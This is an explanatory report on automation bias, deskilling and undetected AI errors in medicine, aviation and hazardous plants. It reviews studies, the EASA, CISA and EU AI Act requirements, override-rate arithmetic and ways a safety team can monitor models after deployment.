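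The last column of the table shows that, even with the software on, doctors found adenomas less often than they had before it arrived. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, but Budzyń and colleagues think it more likely that exposure to AI made the doctors less vigilant and that the software made up for only part of the loss. If so, randomised trials may exaggerate the software's benefit, because they compare its use with the unaided work of doctors it has already made less careful.

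The fall was also uneven, at 8 and 12 points in the two centres that started with the highest rates but only about 1 and 4 points in the others. Some of this could be chance, since an unusually good three months tends to be followed by a more ordinary three. Five of the 19 doctors account for about two-thirds of the missing detections. Detection of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, did not change.

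Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the fall. The researchers later described their study as hypothesis-generating.

### A Norwegian trial that found no loss

The best contrary evidence comes from Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. In Norway, 13 doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

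| | Before | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse once they no longer had the software. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate of 0.69 is below that range, so a loss that large is unlikely among these doctors.

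The studies measured slightly different things. The Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may therefore be temporary. The Norwegian trial also left out polyps under 5 mm, so it could have missed a decline in finding them. The experienced Norwegian doctors gained nothing from the software, perhaps because some of them disliked it and paid it little attention, and doctors who ignore a tool are unlikely to become dependent on it.

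The inexperienced doctors were still learning, so ordinary improvement could hide some loss of skill over the average of 17 months between their first and last phases. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) even reports better later performance by trainees who had learned with AI, but it is a retrospective study of only six doctors.

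Together, the studies cast doubt on a lasting loss of skill after a few months. A temporary loss of attention remains plausible, and it would matter at any site that uses AI on most days and expects people to manage without it on other days.

### Bainbridge's argument

The concern is much older than this software. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied process operators, set it out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify, she argued, and leave operators the ones they don't. The operator's job becomes watching the automation and taking over when it fails. This is harder than the old job in three ways:

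- An operator usually has to take over when the process is behaving strangely, which calls for more skill than normal running. But skill fades without practice, and the automation now does the work that provided it.
- People can't stay attentive for long to a display on which almost nothing happens.
- If a computer has the job because it decides better or faster than a person, a person can't easily check its decisions as it makes them.

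She concluded that the most reliable automation may need the most operator training, because its operators get the least practice. The first generation of operators can also give a misleading picture, since they still have skills from manual control. In Yokkaichi, the operators who set the two valves by hand until 2022 know how the column responds, but someone hired in 2030 may never have set them by hand.

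Automated screening at nuclear plants has a similar effect, because newer screeners see fewer ordinary leaks with which to compare an odd one.

Bainbridge's argument about practice doesn't fit the Polish result well. Those doctors had decades of experience and did nearly half of their examinations without AI, yet their detection rate fell within about three months. If the fall was real, reduced attention is a more likely cause than forgotten technique.

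### When the advice is wrong

Doctors can keep their skills and still follow bad advice. In Dratsch and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was a new AI system. The suggested category was correct for the first ten, which built trust, but wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up experiment. Twenty trainee radiologists read descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer, and chose the next step, such as a biopsy or a routine check the following year. Half of the estimates were deliberately wrong. The table shows how often people in each experiment gave the right answer.

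| Experiment and group | With correct advice | With wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, inexperienced radiologists | 80% | 20% |
| 2023, moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| 2023, very experienced | 82% | 46% |
| 2026, early-stage trainees | 77% | 45% |
| 2026, advanced trainees | 91% | 89% |

For the malignant cases in the 2026 study, early-stage trainees chose the right step 92% of the time with correct advice and 48% with wrong advice. Each figure is based on only 25 answers.

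The advanced trainees in 2026 resisted wrong advice much better than the very experienced radiologists in 2023, who had practised for more than 15 years on average, according to RSNA, which published the 2023 study. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. The 2026 cases described the findings in words, and the wrong estimates were off by 33 to 80 percentage points. The trainees also had good reason to be suspicious, because half of the estimates were wrong. The 2023 radiologists had to judge real images after ten correct suggestions in a row.

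Silent errors in operation are more like the 2023 task because they are usually small and follow a long run of correct outputs. A corrosion rate of 0.27 mm a year instead of 0.30 gives a planner no obvious reason to doubt it.

Neither table column shows how the same people would have done without advice, so part of each gap may reflect how much correct advice helped them. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* by having nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without a commercial AI product, at least four weeks apart. Ten scans contained places that the software had wrongly marked as aneurysms (bulges in an artery). The inexperienced readers called those places clearly normal in 19 of 30 ratings without AI, but in only seven with the false marks. The very experienced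 readers did so in 19 of 30 both times.

The same software helped the inexperienced readers find all of the real aneurysms, compared with 69% without it. A hospital that removed the AI to prevent automation bias would therefore lose this improvement in detection.

An error of omission is harder to notice because there is nothing on the screen to question. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The readers apparently treated the lack of a mark as reassurance. Nurses could be similarly reassured when a patient has no sepsis alert, and planners when a power line is ranked as low risk.

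People don't always defer to AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right final decision when the mistaken first opinion came from AI rather than a person. They also dismissed a few correct AI findings. Final accuracy was 80.8% with AI as the first reader and 85.0% with a person, so the extra scepticism did not make up for the AI's additional false alarms.

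### How far this applies to control rooms

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flight task with or without an automated aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed events that the aid didn't flag, and some followed its wrong instructions even though reliable instruments contradicted them. They weren't trained operators, but they made the same two kinds of error as people in the medical studies.

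There is also some evidence of lost skill in aviation. In their reply to letters about the Polish study, Budzyń and two colleagues cite Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), who found that heavy use of automation had diminished pilots' manual skills.

The effects found in medicine probably run in the same direction at hazardous plants, but the percentages don't carry over. The evidence is narrow even within medicine. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) notes that the controlled experiments concern mammography, chest X-rays and pathology. It calls applying them to ultrasound extrapolation, and applying them to a refinery is a much larger step.

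Control-room operators have some advantages over radiologists. They work in teams and can compare the AI's advice with trends in pressure, temperature and flow, and a shutdown system may stop the plant if they make a mistake. Inspection planners have a harder job checking the AI. A radiologist can check a mark in seconds by looking at that part of the image, but a planner who doubts a corrosion rate has to find old thickness readings or send someone to take new ones. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more as advice becomes harder to check. Inspection planners may therefore be more likely than radiologists to defer to the AI.

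A plant's engineers could measure this themselves, for example on Ung's open-access simulator of a chemical process. They could run the same faults with correct advice, wrong advice and no advice, and compare new operators with experienced ones. The runs without advice would let them separate the harm done by wrong advice from the effect of not having correct advice.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

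Training and warnings are the cheapest remedies, but they don't seem to be enough. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour AI course. Those who received advice with deliberate errors still reasoned less accurately than those who received error-free advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. In a chest X-ray experiment, clinicians followed wrong advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable.

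Another idea is for people to decide before they see the AI's answer, so that it can't influence their first decision. Sánchez favours this but presents it as part of a framework, not as a tested result. Kim and colleagues told their readers to look at the AI's marks first, which may have increased the bias, but they didn't try the opposite order. In their study, AI cut the average reading time from 179 to 136 seconds, and deciding first would probably lose much of that saving. A plant could reserve the method for decisions with serious consequences. The method would also give the plant a record of how often the AI led people to change a right answer to a wrong one, and the reverse.

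*Seeded test cases* are cases with known answers that a safety team mixes into ordinary work. Some should contain wrong AI advice, including missing warnings that the AI should have raised. The experiments above show that seeded cases can measure how well people catch errors, but not that regular testing makes people better at catching them. In live work, the team must be able to withdraw a seeded case before anyone acts on it.

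Regular work without AI is often recommended to preserve skills, but there is little evidence that it does. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), a letter responding to the Polish study, recommends planned periods with the AI switched off, in routine work or simulation, and separate audits of performance with and without it. The letter also points out that people who no longer search for polyps may use their attention well elsewhere, so a decline in one skill is harmful only if the organisation still needs that skill. The doctors in the Polish study already worked without AI on many days. If AI caused their fall in detection, this frequent practice did not prevent it, though separate audits would have revealed it.

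Drills with the AI switched off test the fallback. For a process plant, a useful drill would start in the middle of a disturbance, after the AI has changed several settings. Bainbridge recommended short periods of manual control and simulator practice. But drills without the AI don't prepare people for its mistakes, so some drills should leave it on and make its output wrong.

None of this helps if reviewers lack the time or authority to disagree with the AI. Two radiologists in Kim and colleagues' study said they would feel obliged to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it. Another said that referring doctors become uneasy about such findings, so the radiologist has to justify any different opinion. If rejecting the AI's output takes a written explanation and accepting it takes one click, a busy reviewer will accept it more often than the evidence warrants. Asking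 for a short reason in both cases, at least for a sample of decisions, would make the effort more equal. The support for this comes from radiologists' comments, but a controlled comparison would be easy to run.

### What a low override rate means

Many organisations record how often people reject the AI's output. This *override rate* is easy to collect, but a low rate doesn't prove that the model is good. Suppose two sites each review 1,000 outputs, and nobody rejects a correct one.

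| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 10 | 50 |
| Share that reviewers catch | 80% | 16% |
| Overrides | 8 | 8 |
| Wrong outputs that pass | 2 | 42 |

Both sites have an override rate of 0.8%, but 21 times as many errors get through at site B. In general, if *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong outputs that reviewers catch, and *f* the share of correct outputs that they reject by mistake, then:

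*override rate* = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

The rate at which reviewers reject the AI's outputs is not enough to establish how good the model is or how well people are checking it. A high rate may mean that the model is poor, or that reviewers distrust a good model and reject its correct outputs. A change in the rate is also ambiguous. If it falls from 3% to 1% in a year, the model may have improved, or reviewers may have grown used to accepting its answers.

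Seeded cases give an estimate of *c*. If 25 wrong outputs were added to the work, reviewers at site A would catch about 20 and those at site B about four, so the difference would be obvious within weeks. Blind sampling can give an estimate of *e*. Sánchez proposes override rates and tests of unassisted skill as possible safety indicators, but says both still need validation.

The estimate from seeded cases depends on which errors are planted in them. A safety team tends to invent mistakes it can recognise, such as a corrosion rate ten times too low. Reviewers who catch all of those may still miss a rate that is 10% too low, so some seeded errors should be as small as the ones the team is worried about.

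## What aviation, industrial and European rules require

Laws written for AI usually don't require operators to plant test cases or sample automated decisions. Three texts set out what regulators want instead, or will soon want. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed specifications for AI in aviation. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners have published principles for AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The EU's AI Act covers many sectors, and its strictest duties begin in December 2027.

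| | EASA's proposal | CISA's principles | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI in aviation, up to automatic action under human oversight | Machine learning, language models and agents in industrial control | Listed uses, and safety components of regulated products |
| Operating conditions | The applicant defines them and shows that the data represent them | The owner learns where the AI fails and sets safe bounds | The provider states the purpose, the accuracy and what affects it |
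| Monitoring in use | Indicators, detection of deviations, traceable records | Logs of inputs and outputs, checks for drift | The provider collects performance data, and the user monitors and keeps logs |
| Who can stop it | Trained users with a workable override | The operator, on conditions in the vendor's contract | People whom the user assigns to oversee it |
| Binding? | Not yet | No | Yes, with fines |

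### The aviation proposal

EASA's notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, responds to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, according to its summary. Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation law so that those requirements take effect through the sector's own rules rather than applying to aircraft directly.

EASA accepted comments on the notice from 10 November 2025 to 10 March 2026, according to its consultation list. EASA (2026) still described the notice as a proposal in a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. A second notice is to connect the specifications to existing aviation regulations. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA planned it for 2026.

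The agency sorts AI by its relation to the person using it:

- Level 0 gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision.
- Level 1 helps a person to interpret information or to decide.
- Level 2 takes decisions or actions automatically while a person oversees it.
- Level 3 operates with little or no human intervention in real time.

According to Unmanned Airspace, the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning at Levels 1 and 2 and leaves generative AI for later. In June, EASA (2026) released draft guidance on Level 3 and on reinforcement learning, the method used for the Yokkaichi controller. It accepted comments until 12 August.

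The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants a firmer limit. It says in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that authority to decide must remain with people alone, and warns against rules that could give AI even limited authority where safety is critical. Level 2 is hard to reconcile with that position. EASA says it will at first limit how critical an AI system's function may be.

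EASA's September paper contains an idea that would be useful well beyond aviation. A tool may need no formal qualification if people fully and independently verify its output, but if a safety-related activity relies on the output without that check, the tool has to qualify to a level that matches the risk. By that test, the corrosion model in the first section would have needed qualification from the day the planners stopped reviewing its dates, even though it never controls a valve.

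### A camera that watches the runway

Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists the visual detection of runway incursions as a candidate use. A runway incursion occurs when an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway that should be clear. Suppose a manufacturer builds a camera system that warns pilots of incursions during the approach. The system only informs the crew, so it belongs to Level 1. The figures below are invented, but the steps follow EASA's guidance.

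The manufacturer first defines the operating conditions. The system might work by day, with visibility above 5 km, on paved runways without snow, between 3 km and 500 m from touchdown. The airliner also flies at night and in snow, so its operating conditions are broader than the neural network's. The equipment has to detect when it is outside its conditions and alert the crew that it is not monitoring the runway. Otherwise pilots may take the absence of a warning to mean that the runway is clear. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that EASA gives only limited guidance on deriving the network's conditions from those of the whole system.

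The images used for training, validation and testing have to represent the operating conditions, and the three sets have to be independent of each other. If frames from one landing appear in both the training and the test set, the network can score well by recognising that landing. EASA also wants evidence that the data has no gaps. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) describes one method, which divides the conditions into small boxes and counts the data in each. With five conditions, such as distance and sun angle, and five bands for each, there are 5⁵, or 3,125, boxes, so a set of 100,000 images gives 32 per box on average. With ten conditions there are nearly 9.8 million boxes, and the same set leaves almost all of them empty. The manufacturer then has to argue that the network behaves sensibly between the boxes it has tested.

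Engineers normally draw the development process as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through tests. EASA extends this to a W, adding phases for training the model and verifying it. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) explains that applicants must provide quantifiable bounds on how well the results generalise, and evidence that the model is stable across all its operating conditions, including rare ones.

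A simple bound shows what such a number can and can't do. Suppose the network misses the obstruction in 1% of *N* independent test images. With 95% confidence, its true miss rate in the same mix of conditions is at most

1% + √(ln 20 / 2*N*)

For 10,000 images, the second term is 1.2 percentage points, so the bound is 2.2%. But this is an average. If low sun affects one approach in 100 and the network then misses half of all obstructions, low sun adds only half a percentage point to the overall rate. The network could still pass, and every aircraft carrying it would have the same weakness, so the count for each box matters more than the average.

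For small networks, engineers can sometimes replace testing with proof. A program called Reluplex turns a network's arithmetic into a set of constraints, adds the constraint that a safety property fails, and searches for an input that satisfies them all. If none exists, the property holds for every input in the stated range. Researchers used Reluplex to prove ten properties of early neural networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones how to avoid collisions. Those networks take only a few numbers as input, such as distance and speed. A camera image has millions of pixels, and it is hard to specify which combinations of them show a truck on the runway.

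Under DO-178C, the standard for conventional aviation software, engineers trace each requirement to the code and back. This is difficult for neural networks because no particular weight corresponds to a requirement, so a reviewer can't find a faulty weight the way they could find a faulty line of code. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that tracing fails because neural networks aren't deterministic. That overstates the problem, since a network with fixed weights normally gives the same output for the same input. EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, is writing a standard for AI, ED-324, with a target date of December 2026.

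The camera system is not allowed to keep learning once it is in service. EASA told Halldale that engineers must retrain a model offline and introduce the new version through a documented change process. The organisation also has to define performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records. False warnings will be easy to count because pilots will complain about them, but someone would have to compare the system's log with another record, such as the airport's ground radar data, to count the obstructions it missed.

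### What CISA's principles say about safety decisions

CISA's principles are voluntary, but their scope is wide, and owners may also apply them to older statistical methods.

The warning about safety decisions, quoted in the first section, is unclear about which systems it covers, because its full subject is "AI such as LLMs" (large language models). The concern about fabricated data suggests that it means language models, but the agencies also doubt that AI in general is reliable enough to make critical decisions independently. One plant could apply the warning only to chatbots, while another could also apply it to its corrosion model. The phrase "almost certainly should not" is also weaker than a prohibition.

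In Alhazmi's later experiments, language models kept a simulated plant within limits in nearly every episode, which is evidence against the broadest version of this warning. Cutting production as pressure rises is a safety decision by most definitions, and the models usually made it well. But they chose from a list of actions that engineers had prepared, and separate interlocks controlled when the plant had to stop. The experiments justify further testing of such supervision, but they don't justify replacing a shutdown system with a language model.

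The principles from CISA and other agencies distinguish passive AI systems, which only make recommendations, from active ones, which act on the equipment. Owners can put a passive system's recommendations through the plant's existing change process. With an active system, trouble can escalate before operators notice, so the agencies want safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to prompt a person to intervene. They advise owners to limit active control without a human in the loop. The principles also state that people are ultimately responsible for functional safety, which here means physical safety around the equipment.

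The most useful advice on silent errors concerns records and vendors. The owner should list every AI component and every component that relies on one, as a first step in mapping the decisions that depend on them. It should also log inputs and outputs, and know how many false alarms and misses to expect relative to how often the real event occurs. A vendor should tell its customers if it finds signs that the AI can give improper advice. For example, if ten refineries use the same corrosion model and one discovers that it is wrong for a certain steel, the other nine need to know.

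The agencies tell owners to update models continuously with new plant data, whereas EASA allows new versions only after a controlled change. The two are compatible if "continuously" means regularly and with review, but a plant that retrains its models automatically could change its inspection intervals without anyone approving it. The agencies also expect mature operators to move some software thresholds from fixed setpoints to *anomaly detection*, which flags departures from the usual pattern. An anomaly detector that learns from recent data can stop flagging a slow deterioration, so a plant should also keep the fixed limit, which doesn't shift with the data.

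### Which systems the AI Act covers, and from when

Most of the AI Act's duties concern *high-risk* systems, which it identifies through two annexes. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including AI that serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on medical devices and pressure equipment. An AI safety component of a product covered by these laws is high-risk if an outside body has to assess the product before it goes on sale.

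These duties were to start for Annex III systems on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation known as the AI Omnibus came into force on 27 July and postponed them. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems under Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I. The law firm adds that not every AI system in a listed sector is high-risk. *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, treats machinery as a special case, so a machine builder shouldn't assume that the 2028 date applies unchanged.

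If the systems in the earlier sections ran in the EU, they would probably fall as follows.

| System | Probable treatment | Duties from |
|---|---|---|
| Model that helps decide on power shutoffs | Annex III, if it is a safety component | 2 December 2027 |
| Multi-year ranking of power lines | Unclear | 2 December 2027, if covered |
| Sepsis model | Annex I, if it is a medical device that an outside body must assess | 2 August 2028 |
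| Driverless taxi | Annex I, but through vehicle-approval rules | When those rules change |
| Corrosion model at a refinery | Probably neither annex | – |

The uncertainty comes from the term "safety component". The 2024 text defines this as a component that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. A ranking that sends crews to the wrong lines for years could meet the second condition. But the Act's preamble describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that *directly* protect the infrastructure or people, and gives water-pressure monitoring as an example. A power company could reasonably argue that its ranking protects people only indirectly, through the crews.

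The corrosion model is even easier to exclude from the high-risk category. Making petrol is not on the list of infrastructure uses. The model also isn't part of the vessel the manufacturer sold, so the pressure equipment rules probably don't make it high-risk. The same software could be high-risk if a gas supplier used it to protect its pipes.

Two further provisions narrow the coverage. A provider can document why a system on the Annex III list poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a preparatory task. If a system sorts reports for a committee that never sees most of them, the sorting determines what happens to those unseen reports, even though it sounds like a preparatory task. The 2024 text also exempts most systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A model that a company installs in 2026 and leaves unchanged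 may therefore never come under these duties, even if the plant around it changes.

### What the Act requires

The Act distinguishes between the *provider*, which develops a system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, and the *deployer*, which uses it. A utility that builds a model for its own use is both provider and deployer.

The provider must run a risk management process throughout the system's life, identifying known and reasonably foreseeable risks, reducing them, and testing the system against metrics and thresholds set beforehand. In the instructions, the provider must state the system's purpose, its accuracy and the circumstances that may affect that accuracy. This information is the Act's nearest equivalent to operating conditions. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure, so much depends on how finely the provider breaks down the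 results. In the corrosion example, a single accuracy figure for all steels would have hidden the error.

The system must also record events automatically. Both provider and deployer must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is enough for a sepsis warning. In the corrosion example, however, the crew measures the wall 5.6 years after the model sets the date. A company that deleted its logs after six months could not compare the prediction with the measurement, so it should keep them for at least two inspection intervals.

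The Act is unusually specific about human oversight. The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The provider must also design the system so that overseers can remain aware of automation bias, although the previous section showed that awareness alone does little to prevent it. The deployer must give overseers training, authority and support, and a shift supervisor could cite this requirement when a manager insists that the model keep running.

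The deployer must follow the instructions, monitor the system and, where it controls the inputs, make sure they are relevant and representative. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. This duty assumes that the plant can manage without the system, yet the Act mentions backup plans only as one possible way to achieve robustness. The provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as the system is in use.

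Breaking these duties can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

### Would a silent error be a serious incident?

The Act obliges providers to report *serious incidents*. In the 2024 text, that means an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
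- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Suppose a gas supplier uses a corrosion model that counts as a safety component, and the model underestimates the corrosion of one type of steel by 10%.

| Stage | Serious incident? | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| The model sets late inspection dates, and nobody notices | No | Ordinary monitoring |
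| Engineers find that thirty pipes are thinner than predicted | No, since no harm has followed | Suspension and notice to the provider and authorities, if the system presents a risk |
| A pipe leaks, and the supplier restores the gas after two days | Probably not, because the disruption is reversible | As above, unless the leak did serious harm |
| A leak causes an explosion that injures people | Yes, if the model contributed | A report to the authorities |

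The provider must report an incident once it establishes a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for irreversible disruption of infrastructure.

A slow, unnoticed error is therefore not a reportable serious incident for most of the time it exists. Once it becomes reportable, the words "directly or indirectly" prevent a provider from escaping the duty to report merely because a planner chose the date. But somebody must first suspect the model, which is unlikely if no record of its original prediction survives.

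The law could do the most good in the second row's case, where engineers know about a fault that may exist at every other site with the same model and nobody has been hurt yet. Whether they must tell the authorities depends on whether 11% less margin counts as a "risk" under the Act, which covers dangers beyond what is reasonable and acceptable. The supplier could argue that it doesn't, because every pipe still meets its minimum thickness. A voluntary agreement to share such findings would avoid that argument, and CISA's advice on vendor notices is a model for it.

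### Nuclear plants, refineries and functional-safety standards

Nuclear regulators have mostly applied their existing rules to AI. In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sets goals and lets licensees choose how to meet them, but they must show that they have reduced risk as far as is reasonably practicable. A licensee may propose using AI but must justify it. In 2024 the ONR, the NRC and Canada's nuclear regulator jointly published guidance on developing AI for nuclear use. Under this guidance, the care required depends on the consequences of a failure and on how autonomously the AI acts.

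The NRC has no regulation specific to AI that screens problem reports, but its quality-assurance rules require plants to promptly identify and correct conditions adverse to quality. If a condition is significant, the plant must also find the cause and prevent a repeat. If a model wrongly labels the leaking bearing "not significant" and nobody looks for the cause, the plant may be in breach regardless of the software it used.

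US workplace-safety law works similarly. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration has no AI-specific rule, but its process safety management standard covers refineries and chemical plants that hold large amounts of dangerous substances. These sites must inspect equipment at intervals consistent with good engineering practice and review changes to technology and procedures before making them. Replacing an inspector's calculation with a model is arguably such a change. They must also investigate any incident that could reasonably have caused a catastrophic release. This duty begins earlier than the AI Act's duty to report, since nobody has to be hurt, but the company doesn't have to share its findings unless an inspector requests them.

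*Functional safety* is the engineering of equipment that brings a process to a safe state when something goes wrong, such as a high-pressure trip. Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, have published a technical report on AI in this field, TR 5469. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) describes three uses:

- AI performs part of a safety function, for example by recognising a person inside a robot's cage.
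- Conventional safety functions guard equipment that AI controls, as the interlocks do at Yokkaichi.
- Engineers use AI to design or develop a safety function.

The report gives information and sets no requirements. The first part of its successor, TS 22440, is titled "Requirements" (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1*). BSI, the British standards body, says the series keeps the same scope, with specific details on machine learning and general considerations on security threats. The series was unfinished in spring 2026. The vote on a committee draft of the examples closed on 11 April (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*).

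A model that ranks vessels for inspection fits none of the three uses well. It performs no safety function and controls no equipment, but its rankings may determine when people test the relief valves that the safety functions depend on.

### Should AI perform safety functions?

The best argument for keeping AI out is that it is hard to prove that it fails rarely enough. Functional-safety engineers grade protective functions by how rarely they may fail. At the third of four grades, a function that acts only occasionally must fail in fewer than one in 1,000 demands. As with the school buses, proving this by testing alone takes about 3,000 realistic demands without a failure. A plant that needs the function once a year would take 3,000 years to complete the test, so the demands have to be simulated, and the proof is only as good as the simulator. Each retrained version also needs new evidence.

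The same arithmetic applies to ordinary software, but engineers accept it because they can keep it simple and read its logic. A pressure trip, for example, needs little more than a comparison of two numbers. Engineers can't check a neural network this way, so they have to rely on testing unless the network is small enough for formal proof. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the basic functional-safety standard, advises against using AI to correct faults at all but the lowest safety grade. Replacing an adequate pressure switch with a learned model adds uncertainty for little gain.

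The argument for allowing AI starts with hazards that a pressure switch can't detect, such as a truck on a runway. The alternative to an imperfect AI detector in such cases is a person watching through a window, who may be tired. EASA says that some AI reduces existing risks or allows improvements that conventional methods can't achieve.

Suppose crews fail to see five of every 100 obstructed runways in time. If a camera system catches 80% of the cases they miss, only one remains. An added safeguard can therefore help even if its failure rate is far higher than one in 1,000. This holds only if the crews and the camera fail for different reasons. If low sun blinds both, the camera may catch two of the five and leave three. Crews may also look less carefully once they have the camera. At a catch rate of 80%, they would have to miss five times as many obstructed runways, or 25 in 100, before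 the benefit disappeared. False warnings can also lead to aborted landings, which carry their own risk.

Both arguments are right, but about different equipment. A learned model should not replace a simple, proven trip, but it may benefit a plant considerably by adding a check where none exists, provided that the older safeguards stay and don't depend on it. The arguments conflict where AI would take over a task that people now do badly and no conventional device can do. The decision then depends on how often people fail at the task, which few operators have measured.

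A ban on AI in safety functions would also not affect the corrosion model, since it only plans inspections. EASA distinguishes between outputs that someone independently verifies and outputs that people simply rely on, and that distinction would cover the model. A refinery can adopt it without waiting for a regulator by listing every model output that goes into a schedule, setting or work order and recording who checks it against something other than the model.

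## How a safety team can detect small, repeated errors

To find errors that trigger no alarm, a safety team can also start with a list of every model output that enters a schedule or work order. The team can then monitor signals that are easy to collect, have people make fresh decisions on a random sample of cases, track what later happens to the equipment, and agree in advance on what to do when a measurement crosses a limit.

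A hypothetical nuclear plant illustrates how many errors each step can detect. Its staff file 9,000 condition reports a year. A model labels 60% of them, or 5,400, without human review. Screeners then re-label 5% of those, or 270 a year, without seeing the model's labels.

This kind of monitoring still seems uncommon, even in medicine, where most of the published trials took place. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Only 9% of the tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

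### Tracing where each output goes

The plant's model assigns a significance label, a priority, an owner and a trend code. The team writes down who or what uses each one next. The users of the significance label would include the engineers who look for causes, the managers' meeting and the inspectors.

The list shows which errors could do the most harm and where to look once someone has found one, but it does not detect errors by itself. An engineer might need a few weeks to compile it. The engineer should talk to the people who use the labels as well as read the system diagrams, because private spreadsheets that draw on the labels are easy to miss.

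The team also needs a record of each decision. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) recommends logging inputs, outputs, system states and errors with matching timestamps, so that people can later reconstruct what the software did. For the plant, this means storing the report as the model received it, the model version, the stated probability, the label and the number of any work order that followed. Without the work order number, someone could correct a label in November and leave the repair date from July unchanged.

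### What each signal catches and misses

| Signal | Catches | Misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as unknown equipment names or empty fields | Renamed departments, broken data links | Errors on ordinary-looking reports | False leads, for instance during refuelling |
| Outputs, such as the share of reports automated | Sudden changes in the model's behaviour | Wrong labels that leave the totals unchanged | Very little |
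| Overrides | Errors that people notice | Errors that people accept | Little, if software records them |
| Blind sample | Errors that screeners recognise | Rare errors, and mistakes that screeners share | About $30,000 a year |
| Later outcomes | Errors that neither the model nor the screeners could see at the time | Harm that has not happened yet | Years of waiting and record-keeping |

The $30,000 figure is based on the $112 per report that one utility in EPRI's survey spent on manual screening. At that price, screening all 5,400 reports by hand would cost about $600,000.

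Inputs and outputs are useful because the team can watch them without knowing the right answers. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) explains that tracking a model's error rate is impractical when correct answers arrive late, so teams watch substitutes. This assumes that a change in the inputs or predictions points to a loss of accuracy. Either can happen without the other, and Dolin and colleagues sensibly use separate statistical tests for a change in the data and a loss of performance.

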